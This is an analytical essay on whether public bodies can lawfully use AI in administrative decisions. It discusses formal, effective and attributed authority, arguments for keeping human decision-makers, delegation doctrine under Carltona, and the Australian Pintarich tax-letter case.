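# Human decision-making authority as a condition for lawful AI use in administrative decisions

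## Administrative decisions and the ways AI enters them

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body, under a legal power, that affects the rights or interests of a particular person. Examples include refusing a visa, assessing a tax bill and granting a licence. Officials make a very large number of these decisions and have long used computers to help. Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of a computer system, based on either fixed rules or artificial intelligence, to carry out part or all of an administrative decision.

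The power to decide comes from law, usually from a statute that names an office and sets out what its holder may or must do. Legislatures delegate because they cannot do the work themselves. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, traces how the Canadian Parliament of the early 1900s created expert boards for railways, grain supply and international water boundaries, which Cabinet lacked the capacity and expertise to handle. Some delegated powers leave almost nothing to decide. A dog owner in Vancouver who supplies the right information and pays the fee gets a licence. Deciding whether a dog is "aggressive", and so falls under the city's muzzle rules, takes judgement, and in many legal systems there is much more caution about automating that sort of decision.

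Since the power belongs to a particular office, it matters who actually uses it. An official who signs whatever a computer produces may not be deciding anything, which can put the lawfulness of the result in doubt. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) said that the first question for a public body considering automation is whether it has the legal power to make decisions in this way at all.

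### The steps of a decision

In the comparative study *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), Ferrari Zumbini describes traditional administrative decision-making as deductive. An official starts from a general rule, examines the facts, applies the relevant criteria and reaches a conclusion. The official then gives reasons, setting out the facts and legal grounds so that the person affected and, if necessary, a court can check them. Legal systems differ on how far officials must give reasons. Sales points out that English law imposes no general duty to do so, though a statute or the requirements of fairness often create one.

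Suppose a statute allows the head of a welfare agency to pay weekly disability support to anyone whose condition substantially limits daily life, at a rate that rises with the hours of care the person needs. A claimant sends in a form, two medical reports and a letter from the sister who helps her wash and cook. An officer acting for the agency head must find out what the claimant can and cannot do, judge whether the limits are "substantial", grant or refuse the claim, set the rate, and write to her explaining the decision.

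A computer can be used at any of these points. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) drafts the country's federal legislation. Its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) defines automated decision making broadly to include matching data to establish facts, providing officials with commentary on law or policy, preparing a summary or preliminary assessment, recommending a decision, and making one.

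### One claim, handled five ways

The same disability claim could go through the agency under any of these arrangements.

1. Software calculates the amount. The officer reads the evidence, finds that the claimant qualifies and enters her hours of care. The program applies the statutory formula and returns a weekly rate. The officer fixes the result on eligibility, and the legislature fixed the arithmetic when it enacted the formula. As long as the code matches the formula, the program settles nothing of its own.
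2. AI summarises the file. A language model condenses forty pages into one, and the officer decides from that page. She still fixes the result, but on the facts that reach her. If the summary omits the sister's letter, she decides a different case from the one the claimant put. McCann raises this worry about software that processes an application before a front-line worker sees it: the software compresses and transforms the information, and the transformations contain policy choices that people often make only implicitly.
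3. AI recommends an outcome. The system proposes refusal, perhaps with a score, and the officer accepts the proposal or departs from it. On paper she fixes the result. Whether she does so in fact depends on her access to the file, the time she has, and what happens to her when she disagrees.
4. AI's outcome stands unless an official intervenes. The system refuses the claim and the letter goes out in five days unless somebody stops it. The system fixes the result in every case that nobody opens, and the officer fixes it in the few she picks out.
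5. AI decides alone. The system fixes each result. People influence outcomes only in bulk, by choosing the rules, the training data or the score at which a claim fails.

Sales has a vocabulary for the human's position. A person is "in the loop" when AI serves as an aid to an active human decision-taker, "over the loop" when the person supervises without taking part in individual cases, and "out of the loop" when the system runs without either. Ferrari Zumbini prefers to sort decisions into human, automated and hybrid. "Hybrid" is a very roomy category, though. It can take in both the officer who reads a machine summary and the officer who has five days to stop a letter she doesn't know about, and those two have quite different amounts of control. (Data protection law has a separate test, for decisions that are "solely automated".)

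### Formal, effective and attributed authority

Formal authority is the legal power to make a decision, and it belongs to the office that the law names. Effective authority is the practical ability to determine the outcome of a case, including the ability to depart from a system's proposal. When software only calculates the amount due on a claim, the officer exercises both, because she acts under the agency head's legal power and her judgement determines whether the claim succeeds.

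Formal authority over a decision and actual control of it can separate without any change in the law. Suppose an agency adopts a system that recommends a decision on each claim, and gives an officer sixty claims a day. She can accept a recommendation with one click, but to reject one she must write a page of justification and find a manager to countersign it. Her formal authority under the statute is unchanged, but the recommendation now determines the outcome of nearly every claim. This can happen without anyone intending it, and an outsider who read only the statute and the signed decision letters would not notice it.

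Saying that "the system" holds effective authority is shorthand. McCann argues that discretion never resides in an algorithm itself, so where the law calls for discretion, the people and organisation around the algorithm must retain it. The practical power that the officer loses goes to whoever chose the rules, data and thresholds, which may be an in-house policy team or a contractor.

Attributed authority is a legal rule that treats a system's output as the decision of a named person or body. OPC tells Australian agencies that a provision authorising automated decisions must nominate, by position or title, someone with ultimate responsibility, and that drafters usually do this by providing that the system's decision "is taken to be made" by that person. The nominee is normally a minister or the head of the department. Ferrari Zumbini reports that Spain's Law 40/2015 assigns to the public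 authority acts that occur without a civil servant's direct involvement, and that Austrian federal tax law treats decisions from an authority's own IT systems as approved by that authority.

If the disability system refuses a claim on its own under a clause of this kind, the refusal is legally the agency head's decision, even though she has never seen it. This helps the claimant, who knows whose decision to appeal. It does not mean that the agency head could have reached a different result.

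British social security law expressly allows computers to make decisions. Under section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, headed *Use of computers*, an officer may make a benefit decision, and so may "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The provision treats the computer as a decision-maker and makes the officer responsible for running it. In Australia, where Services Australia pays benefits, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 similarly allows the Secretary to arrange for computer programs to make decisions.

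### The criterion, and what it is not

Using AI in an administrative decision is lawful only if the person or body that the law authorizes to make it keeps authority over the outcome.

"Authority over the outcome" has to mean effective authority. Installing software does not change who holds formal authority under a statute, so a criterion about formal authority alone would rule out nothing. "Where the law places it" need not mean with a person. In Britain, a computer may refuse a benefit claim that falls under the 1998 Act without breaching the criterion. The same refusal would breach it under a statute that gave the decision to an officer and made no provision for computers. This reading fits OPC's position for Australia that a system needs express legislative authority before it can make an administrative decision under legislation. "Only if" states a necessary condition, so an officer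 with full control of the outcome can still act unlawfully, for instance by ignoring the medical reports.

Italy has enacted something close to this criterion, in a stricter form. Article 14 of Law 132/2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) limits AI in public administration to supporting official decisions. Its use must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of the person, who remains solely responsible. The Italian legislature thus settled in advance that decision-making authority must lie with a human. In England, the same idea has to come from older doctrines on delegation and discretion, which judges developed without computers in mind.

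The criterion is easily confused with human oversight, which means monitoring a system by testing it before launch, tracking its errors and switching it off when it malfunctions. An agency could do all of that well for the disability system, with monthly audits and a published error rate, without an officer ever deciding a claim. The criterion also differs from human review, in which a person looks at a case again after the decision and may have the power to change it. The claimant has already been refused by then, and if neither she nor anyone else starts a review, only the system will have decided her claim.

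The literature has no settled vocabulary. Ferrari Zumbini uses "human supervision" for approving an algorithm before its release, monitoring it in operation, and checking its output before issuing the final decision. Only the last of these has a person review every case before it is decided. She calls it "ex-post" supervision, although it happens before the claimant receives a decision.

### Rule-based, machine-learning and generative systems

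The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, applies the term "automated system" to everything from programs that calculate a payment rate using a statutory formula to machine-learning tools that make predictions. Sales reserves "AI" for the systems in that range that are self-directed and self-adaptive. The differences between these systems affect who, if anyone, chose the rule behind an outcome and whether the official can see that rule.

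*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides these systems into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. In a hand-coded system, people write every rule. The benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California are of this type. When such platforms failed, the usual cause was a wrongly coded rule or software that distorted the policy. Effective authority can then pass to a programmer who misread the statute, because the software applies that misreading to every claim. The error is at least in a written rule that someone can find and correct, though thousands of interacting rules may be too complex for anyone to follow.

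Machine-learning systems derive their rules from past cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It applies logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, to historical child welfare records. The tool is a glass box because auditors can see which variables raise a score, whereas a deep neural network is a black box because even experts cannot meaningfully inspect what it has learned. Ferrari Zumbini observes that such systems reverse the traditional order of reasoning, since the result comes first and the authority must then work back to reasons that would justify it. An officer can reject an unexplained score but has little chance of showing where it went wrong.

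Generative systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, produce text. Outside companies usually train them for general use, so an agency controls less of the design than it would with its own model. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which the city offered to business owners as a guide to regulation, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The fluency of these systems is a greater problem for decision-making authority. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not reflect the actual basis of its output but may still persuade. In the disability case, a generative system could write the summary, the recommendation and the letter of reasons, and the officer would receive something that already looked like a finished decision. Agentic systems also carry out a series of actions on their own. They might request records, query a doctor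 and close the claim, and it can be hard to identify when anyone made the decision.

The type of system does not determine its role in a decision. An agency can let a hand-coded program decide claims alone and use a very capable language model only to write summaries.

### "Decisional authority" in American practice

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that works on the efficiency and fairness of administrative procedure, addressed the problem before generative AI was widely used in government offices. Its Statement 20, *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), lists nine matters for agencies to consider when they adopt or change AI systems. The first seven are transparency, harmful bias, technical capacity, procurement, data, privacy and security. The eighth is "decisional authority", which is listed separately from oversight, the ninth.

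ACUS describes two dangers under the eighth heading. The first is that operators may hand too much responsibility to a system and fail to catch its mistakes. ACUS thinks this risk is acceptable in some settings, for example where the system has recently proved significantly better than the alternatives. The second is that staff who rely on algorithmic results by reflex may shift discretion from the person who is supposed to exercise it to the system's designer. ACUS calls this a shift of "practical authority", by which it means effective authority, and asks agencies to make sure that the appropriate officials have the knowledge and power to be accountable. Better accuracy addresses the first danger but not the second, because the legislature did not give the decision to the designer, even if the designer's system gets more disability claims right.

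Statement 20 is advice, and agencies can depart from it. However, ACUS's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) again lists the possibility that staff will "devolve too much decisional authority to AI systems".

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the US federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. The inventory excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Many of the listed uses play no part in deciding individual cases, and only about half are in operation or being piloted.

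Agencies themselves classed 445 AI uses as "high-impact". According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), that label now applies where AI output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. The previous administration's test also covered systems that "significantly influence" an outcome. Under the narrower test, agencies downgraded 32 uses between 2024 and 2025, including machine-learning tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of those cases, they explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. An agency's own view of who decides therefore helps determine which safeguards it must report. Even for high-impact systems already in use, Brookings found that over 85% of the entries lacked some of the required information about managing risk.

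## Arguments for keeping the decision with a person

Britain has let computers decide social security claims since 1998, so a legislature can do without an official. People who think the decision should stay with an official usually give one of three independent reasons: that the public entrusted the power to a particular person, that general rules produce the wrong result for some people, or that the state owes anyone it is about to harm a hearing from another human being.

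### Authorisation

1. A public body may decide about someone's rights only under a power that the public has granted through its legislature.
2. The legislature granted this power to the holder of a named office, who is a person.
3. The holder may not pass the power to anyone or anything else without the legislature's permission.

On these premises, the official must keep making the decisions until the legislature says otherwise, regardless of how well she makes them. The agency head in the disability example may be a poor judge of care needs, and a vendor's software may be excellent, but the legislature assigned the decision to her office rather than to the vendor.

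The obvious objection to premise 2 is that the legislature can give the power to someone or something else, and the argument then no longer supports keeping the decision with the official. It could even support keeping the decision with a computer. If a statute reserved a decision for an automated system, an agency that quietly put officers back in charge would violate the same premises.

A defender can accept all of this, because the argument is only about who chooses whether to automate. Often no legislature has made that choice. Sales notes that legislators very often did not think about automation even when passing modern statutes, so their silence is poor evidence that they consented to it. He suggests asking why a statute lists the factors it does. If Parliament wanted consistent outcomes, software may serve that purpose well. If it had fairness, dignity or morality in mind, an automated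 system is unlikely to weigh the listed factors as Parliament intended. Sales thinks Parliament is best placed to give this guidance, but he doubts it will find the time.

So authorisation supports human authority only on a condition, though under an old or silent statute the condition usually holds.

### Individual judgement

Individual justice means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

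1. The state owes each person a decision on the merits of her own case.
2. Any general rule, whether an official wrote it or a computer derived it from data, gives the wrong result for some people.
3. Noticing those people takes judgement that is open to facts nobody foresaw.
4. Only a person has that kind of judgement.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) defends premise 2. Many different rules are possible in any setting, and each fails for a different group of people. A decision-maker who could identify those people in advance would correct the rule for them, but then she would already know the right answers and not need the rule. So somebody is always an exception, through no fault of their own. Rules learned from data are also less stable than human ones, since adding one case to the training set can change the whole rule.

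Suppose a disability claimant's form says that she washes and cooks every day. She manages this because her sister comes to help, but the sister is moving abroad next month. A scoring tool trained on past forms has no variable for this, but an officer who reads a letter from the sister can see that the form will soon be misleading.

In an earlier essay, *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession* (2018), Binns argues that collecting more data may not help the tool catch cases like hers, because the necessary data may never exist. There may be no records of how prisoners rated "high risk" behave after release, because nobody released them, and the same goes for loans that lenders never made to people with low credit scores. In an experiment he describes, he and his colleagues showed people hypothetical automated decisions. One participant objected, "He isn't the same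 person," to a loan refusal based on statistics about earlier borrowers.

That complaint is weaker than it seems, because officials also generalise. An officer who has seen four hundred back injuries has expectations about the next one. The decision-maker must be able to respond to a fact that doesn't fit the pattern.

Current language models can use information that no programmer made a field for, which is a direct objection to premise 4. A model that receives the sister's letter can connect her departure with the answers on the form. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that general-purpose AI can work directly on administrative records and identify the assumptions behind a conclusion. He thinks agencies could build the basic version of his scheme with today's systems, if the systems are tested in each field of use. The objection also weakens Solove and Matsumi's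 (2024) complaint that automated decisions rely too much on quantifiable data and so change the nature of the decision. The complaint applies much more to a risk score than to a system that reads letters. Sales said in November 2025 that AI was not well adapted to judging whether someone is "of good character", but he added "certainly at the moment", and a year has passed since then.

Premise 4 should be dropped, at least as a claim about ability, but two narrower arguments remain. First, exceptions are rare by definition, so a model's average score is weak evidence of how it handles them, and an agency would have to test it on unusual claims in particular. Second, noticing a fact is different from deciding what it should count for. A model can flag that "substantially limits daily life" could refer to the claimant's life today or to her life after her sister has gone, but the statute left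 that decision to the agency head. This second argument is a good one, but its strength comes from the agency head's legal authority to decide.

Binns warns that human judgement can make individual justice unequal if officials look closely at some cases and give others little scrutiny. For example, a claimant whose sister writes a good letter may get an exception, while an equally disabled neighbour with nobody to write for him does not.

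### Dignity

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that respect for dignity is part of how law works. In his Tanner Lectures, Waldron (2009) warned against treating dignity as a moral idea that law merely borrows, since legal principles can be fundamental too. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), he writes that applying a norm to a person is different from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because the person has a point of view and can explain herself. In an essay on the rule of law, he concludes that government should impose no penalty, stigma or serious loss on anyone without a hearing before an impartial tribunal that must act on evidence and argument.

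That argument supports giving the claimant a hearing. To show that a person should make the decision, it also needs the premise that only someone who can understand the claimant's situation can properly attend to her point of view. Sales provides this premise, drawing on Karen Yeung's chapter *Why worry about decision-making by machine?* (2019). He says a hearing is mainly useful because it lets the person give her views, which may include information the decision-maker needs. But he also sees value in "the subjective experience of being listened to by a fellow human being", who can acknowledge and empathise with what she has been through. For example, when a claimant describes needing help to wash, the officer knows what it would be like to need that help.

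Sales also argues that predictive models often rest on the assumption that past behaviour is the best guide to future behaviour, which leaves out a person's capacity to break with her past. This matters a good deal for parole or fraud investigations but has little bearing on how many hours of care someone needs.

Many human procedures, however, are unlike the hearing that Waldron and Sales describe. The disability claimant posts a form and gets a letter back, and the officer who signs it may have spent only four minutes on her case. English law requires an oral hearing only in certain circumstances. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that in mass systems such as welfare, a human decision can be more humiliating than a machine's, because a powerful stranger goes over your failings, ranks you quickly, and may take a dislike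 to you. He suggests that people who already face stigma for claiming benefits might prefer a machine, and cites users of the therapy chatbot Woebot who found it easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged".

The Woebot comparison is weak, since its users chose to talk to it and it had no power over their income. The rest of the objection is harder to dismiss. Defenders of human decision-making can reply that bad hearings are a reason to improve hearings, and that even an officer working on paper can notice an odd sentence and call to ask about it. But she needs time to call and enough authority for the call to make a difference, because a sympathetic listener who can't change the outcome gives the claimant very little. Anyone who defends human decisions on grounds of dignity must therefore support paying for officials who listen. If the state won't pay for them, the dignity argument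 gives little support to keeping an official for appearance's sake.

### The case for letting machines decide

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, start from the flaws in human decision-making. Officials get tired, forget things, favour evidence that confirms what they already believe, and treat people differently by race and gender. Working in groups can make this worse, because members suppress dissent or leave the effort to others. Some of the evidence comes from administrative decisions such as US social security disability claims, where the outcome varies markedly with the official who handles the claim. Coglianese and Lai also cite research suggesting that machine learning could cut the jailing of defendants awaiting trial by up to 42% without any increase in crime. That figure is a projection, whereas the inconsistency among disability officials has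 been measured. Sales concedes that an automated system can check its reasoning against every past decision, which no official can do.

Coglianese and Lehr argue in *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* (2017) that US law does not prevent the use of AI in administrative decisions either. Their argument covers four areas of doctrine.

- Congress must give an agency an intelligible principle when it delegates power. A machine-learning system needs a mathematically precise goal, which Coglianese and Lehr think easily meets that test.
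- Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, the procedure that the Constitution requires depends on the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the burden on government. Automation leaves the first unchanged and can improve the other two.
- Discrimination claims often need proof of intent, which a court will find hard to infer from a black box unless officials showed hostility in some other way.
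- An agency can satisfy the duty to give reasons by explaining what the system optimises and why that goal suits the policy.

Coglianese and Lai add that due process might one day require algorithms, if they prove fairer and more consistent than people.

The due process point is strong if one accepts its test, which counts errors and costs and so favours whatever makes fewer errors at lower cost. The discrimination point is much less comforting, because it shows that the agency would probably win in court, not that it treated the claimant fairly. The delegation point relies on officials programming a precise goal, and Coglianese and Lai say that vague goals such as "reasonableness" won't do. An agency that asks a general-purpose language model whether a condition "substantially limits" daily life has set no such goal. The model's flexibility, which undermines Binns's fourth premise, therefore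 also removes one of Coglianese and Lehr's reasons for thinking that delegation to a machine is safe.

The law has also changed. As Caputo recounts, the Supreme Court declined to revive the nondelegation doctrine in *Consumers' Research* (2025), which helps Coglianese and Lehr's argument. But in *Loper Bright* (2024) it ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of statutes, so an agency has less reason to expect a court to accept the reading of "substantially" built into its model. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Court let the President remove the heads of expert agencies. Caputo reads the recent cases as moving authority to institutions that the Court finds comprehensible and whose responsibility is easy to trace. A black-box model would fit that pattern badly, though none of these cases was about AI.

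Even so, Coglianese and Lehr want governments to keep some way for officials to "engage empathically with the public". This is a concession to the dignity argument, but it would only give people contact with an official, who would not have to make the decision.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq begins with a case that seems to call for a human decision. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq agrees that her case is troubling but denies that it justifies a general right to a human decision.

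Huq's main reason is that a right has to work for everyone who uses it. People who were correctly refused will appeal along with people like Taylor, and an official can't easily tell the two groups apart. Some of the undeserving group, whom Huq calls the Elizabeth Taylors, will succeed and get money that would otherwise have gone to someone else. He develops the point in a magazine article, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* (2021), where wealthy parents challenge their children's low but accurate grades and fallible reviewers give way. There is a large empirical literature on whether reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, and Huq's reading of it in 2020 was that they generally do not.

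He also disputes the claim that machine decisions lack reasons. People supply the reasons earlier, he says, when they choose the data, the variables and the goal. Human officials often give no reasons, and the Supreme Court turns away most appeals without explanation. He adds that a claimant may hope for an official's mercy but has no right to it, because mercy is by definition not owed to anyone.

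Where a machine is suited to the task, Huq would give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must perform to common industry standards. Huq would also require due process, privacy and equality. Taylor could then complain if the background check failed to meet these requirements, but not merely because a check that met them got her case wrong.

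"Suited to the task" is an important limit because Huq excludes decisions that have an ethical or other normative element and decisions where there is nothing measurable to predict. He based this exclusion on what machine learning could do in 2020, so better models might narrow it. For now, his account leaves many evaluative judgements with people, and he disagrees with Binns and Sales less than his article's title suggests.

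### A machine that errs in 2% of cases and an official who errs in 8%

Suppose the disability agency decides 100,000 claims a year. Its officials get 8,000 wrong, and a machine would get 2,000 wrong. Switching to the machine reduces the total by 6,000 errors, but it may also create new ones. If the machine and the officials never err on the same claim, the switch corrects 8,000 decisions but gets 2,000 wrong that officials would have got right. If the officials already err on every claim that the machine gets wrong, the switch corrects 6,000 decisions and creates no new errors. Either way, a claimant who knows nothing special about her own case should prefer the machine.

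If the statute names an official, authorisation is still a reason to keep the decision with her. The error rates are an excellent reason for the legislature to change the law, but they don't permit the agency to act before it does. Waiting would mean 6,000 avoidable errors a year, but the agency would usually measure the 2% figure itself, and it also stands to save the salaries. The case for the official is stronger still where the law gives her discretion. If a statute permits several outcomes, an error rate can show how often each decision-maker strays outside them, but not which lawful outcome to choose. A lower error rate doesn't authorise the agency to take that choice away from the person the legislature gave it to.

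The individual-judgement argument depends on which claims are decided wrongly. Suppose 1,000 of the claims are unusual, like the one from the woman whose sister is leaving.

| Claims | Machine errors | Official errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99,000 ordinary | 1,200 (1.2%) | 7,800 (7.9%) |
| 1,000 unusual | 800 (80%) | 200 (20%) |
| All 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 8,000 (8%) |

On these invented figures, the machine is far more accurate overall but far less accurate on claims like hers. Sending the unusual claims to officials and the rest to the machine would leave 1,400 errors, fewer than either would make alone. But the unusual claims are hard to find, because nobody can list the exceptions in advance. A language model might flag many of them from the letters, and Sales suggests using AI in roughly this way, to raise "red flags" for a human decision-maker. If the model also decides unusual claims as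 well as an official would, however, the second row changes and this argument no longer favours the official. The agency can't tell from the overall 2% whether the model is that good at unusual claims.

The dignity argument is strongest for refusals, especially when the agency withdraws support that someone already lives on. It gives no reason to keep the official for claims that succeed, because few people want a hearing before they receive what they asked for. Suppose the machine grants 60,000 claims and refuses 40,000, with 1,000 mistakes in each group. An official then hears every refused claimant and decides afresh, with her usual 8% error rate. Wrongful refusals fall from 1,000 to 80, but she also grants 3,120 claims that the machine had rightly refused. Total errors rise from 2,000 to 4,200, which illustrates Huq's worry.

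Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to deny a disabled person support than to pay someone who doesn't qualify, which error rates don't measure. A legislature could reasonably decide that wrongful refusals are bad enough, and being heard important enough, to justify the extra payments. Its case would be much weaker if the official spent four minutes on each file and spoke to nobody, because it would be accepting the additional errors without giving applicants a hearing.

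The weekly rate, by contrast, follows from a formula once someone has settled the hours of care. The official has nothing to weigh, and a hearing about the arithmetic would do little for anyone's dignity. If the statute requires an official to set the rate personally, the only argument left for keeping the decision with her is legal authorisation, and a short amendment would remove that requirement.

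## Whether a machine can lawfully exercise an official's power

An agency doesn't need an amendment if the law already lets software use the official's power. In the disability example, the statute gives the decision to the agency head and doesn't mention computers, so her lawyers would have to find permission in the general law on delegation, which judges developed for human deputies.

### Delegation and the *Carltona* exception

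A person who is given a power by the legislature may not pass it to someone else without authority. English lawyers call this the principle of non-delegation. (American lawyers mostly use "nondelegation" for a limit on how much power Congress may give to agencies.) In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, Butler (2025) explains that the principle preserves Parliament's choice of decision-maker and makes clear to Parliament, the courts and the public whom to hold responsible.

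An official can break the rule against delegation without formally transferring any power. In *Lavender* (1970), a British housing minister had a policy of refusing to release land for mineral working whenever the agriculture minister objected. The housing minister formally kept the power to decide, but the court held that he had stopped himself from exercising his own discretion. An officer who always follows a machine's score has much the same problem.

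Authority to delegate can be implied as well as express, and courts imply it quite freely when the person named in the statute could not do all the work alone. For example, they accepted that London's police commissioner did not have to set the conditions for every demonstration near Parliament himself.

Ministers have a wider exception, which comes from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). A company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because a civil servant had made the decision instead of the minister. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have "functions so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", and that they answer to Parliament for what their officials do. Illingworth writes in *Medieval institutions* that the official acts as the minister's alter ego, so the official's decision is constitutionally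 the minister's own. Strictly speaking, this isn't delegation.

Courts have since extended *Carltona* to agencies at arm's length from ministers, but it has limits. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a minister had to consider personally whether to detain someone without trial. The court relied mainly on the wording of the legislation and the seriousness of the power. It also found no evidence that the work would have been too much for one person.

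### Whether the exception covers software

Sales said in November 2025 that nobody can assume *Carltona* covers an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person allows "delegation" to a machine. He expects the question to matter less where a person actively makes the decision with AI as an aid. It becomes serious when the system decides alone, or when a person supervises it without taking part in individual cases.

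Lord Greene's two reasons for the exception make a reasonable case for extending it to software, but both are weaker there than for officials. The first was necessity, since in 1943 most decisions would not have been made at all if officials could not decide for ministers. A department today may have more claims than its staff can handle, but an agency that already employs officers to decide disability claims can carry on without software, though more slowly and at greater cost. The second was that ministers answer to Parliament, which a minister can do for a bad computer system just as she can for a bad official. But she can ask an officer why he refused a particular claim. If an opaque model refused it, she may be able to explain only why the department bought the model, not why the claimant lost.

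Finding implied permission also means inferring what the legislature wanted, and legislatures that want computers to decide have often provided for it expressly. Britain did so for social security in 1998. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, cites a 2017 count of 29 Australian provisions that expressly let computers make decisions, across 11 federal agencies. If a silent statute already gave permission, most of those provisions would have been unnecessary. This isn't conclusive, because legislatures sometimes enact provisions only to remove doubt, but an agency that relies on silence is taking a considerable risk. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, goes further and argues that public law by default attributes statutory powers to a human being who bears political and social responsibility. He concludes that lawyers should be sceptical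 of suggestions that statutory powers can be automated.

### Butler's objection to the focus on the final decision

Butler doubts that the non-delegation principle would do much good even if courts applied it to software. He mainly objects that courts look for whoever made the final decision and pay little attention to the choices that shaped it.

He uses the *New College London* case, in which colleges issued confirmations to the foreign students they accepted, and immigration officers treated these as strong evidence in the students' favour when deciding on visas. The Supreme Court held that the Home Secretary had not delegated her power to the colleges, because her officers made the final decisions and still refused a significant number of students who had confirmations. By the same reasoning, the disability agency could buy a system that recommends an outcome for every claim and keep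 an officer to sign the results. The vendor might have chosen the training data and decided how many wrongful refusals to tolerate, but the officer would still make the final decision.

The same focus on the final decision can also forbid too much. Suppose the agency head works through the system's design herself, approves every rule and threshold, and then lets the system decide claims alone. She has far more influence over the outcomes than an officer who signs recommendations, but because the system makes the final decisions, she needs authority to delegate all of them.

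Butler also criticises courts for treating a power as something an official can delegate either completely or not at all. He finds a better model in *Noon v Matthews* (2014), in which the Conservators of the River Cam in Cambridge had let their river manager prosecute people who operated punts unlawfully. The High Court held that the Conservators had to set the prosecution policy themselves, but that the manager could then decide individual cases under it. If the same approach applied to software, a senior official would have to make the important design choices personally, and the system could then lawfully produce final decisions. One person could make a few dozen such choices but could not check thousands of claims a day.

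This is a promising idea, though Butler concedes that higher courts have not adopted it and that the line between policy and its execution is hard to draw. It works best for systems whose rules a person can read. If the agency head tells a language model to find out whether each claimant's condition "substantially limits daily life", she has set very little policy. Most of it will emerge from how the model treats one file after another. (Where the statute gives her a discretion, further limits apply to how far she can settle cases in advance.)

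### The letter to Mr Pintarich

Sales points out that courts will also have to ask whether a machine's output is legally a "decision". The Federal Court of Australia came close to addressing that question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) told him he owed about A$1.16 million, of which roughly $821,000 was tax and $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the ATO to cancel all the interest, which the law allowed in certain circumstances. The ATO gave the request to Ian Celantano, an authorised officer in Hobart.

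The two men spoke by phone in early December and understood their agreement differently. Celantano noted that Pintarich would pay the tax while the ATO considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank.

On 8 December Celantano entered some details into a template for bulk letters. A computer system generated the letter, which went out under a Deputy Commissioner's name without Celantano having read it. It contained an offer to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, which included estimated interest, by 30 January. Celantano could not later explain how the sentence about interest had got there. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The ATO then told him he still owed the interest, and in May 2016, after several rounds of correspondence, agreed to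 cancel only part of it.

Pintarich argued that the ATO had already used its power to cancel the interest when it sent the letter, so it could not later make a less generous decision. He lost before a single judge in 2017 and lost his appeal by two votes to one in 2018.

All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally read as an offer to settle the whole debt. The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that this did not matter because a decision to cancel interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich time to pay, but he had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel so much.

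The majority took their two-part test from *Semunigus* (1999), a refugee case in which a tribunal member had signed his decision before some late submissions arrived. That dispute was about the outward act, and nobody doubted that the member had thought about the case. The majority acknowledged this difference and accepted that the test might not suit every issue.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process, but thought that this expectation might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". In his view, whether somebody had made a decision should depend on the agency's normal practices and on how its conduct would look to outsiders. Celantano had real authority over the request and was doing his ordinary job. If he had dictated a letter, received it back with a typing error and signed it unread, nobody would deny that he had made a decision. Kerr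 also found it artificial for the ATO to treat the part of the letter about paying by January as a binding decision while disowning the part about interest.

The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because the appeal had too little chance of success (The Tax Institute, 2018).

The requirement of a mental process protected the agency in this case, though it might seem to protect citizens from unthinking machines. A taxpayer had asked for a written commitment, received one from the right office and borrowed money relying on it, but the ATO avoided being bound by proving that its officer had not been thinking about the interest. Kerr also worried about the bank, which had apparently lent money in reliance on the letter. The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair and might leave people unsure whether they could trust official letters, but thought such cases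 were unlikely to arise often. Huggins finds that prediction hard to accept when agencies already use automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

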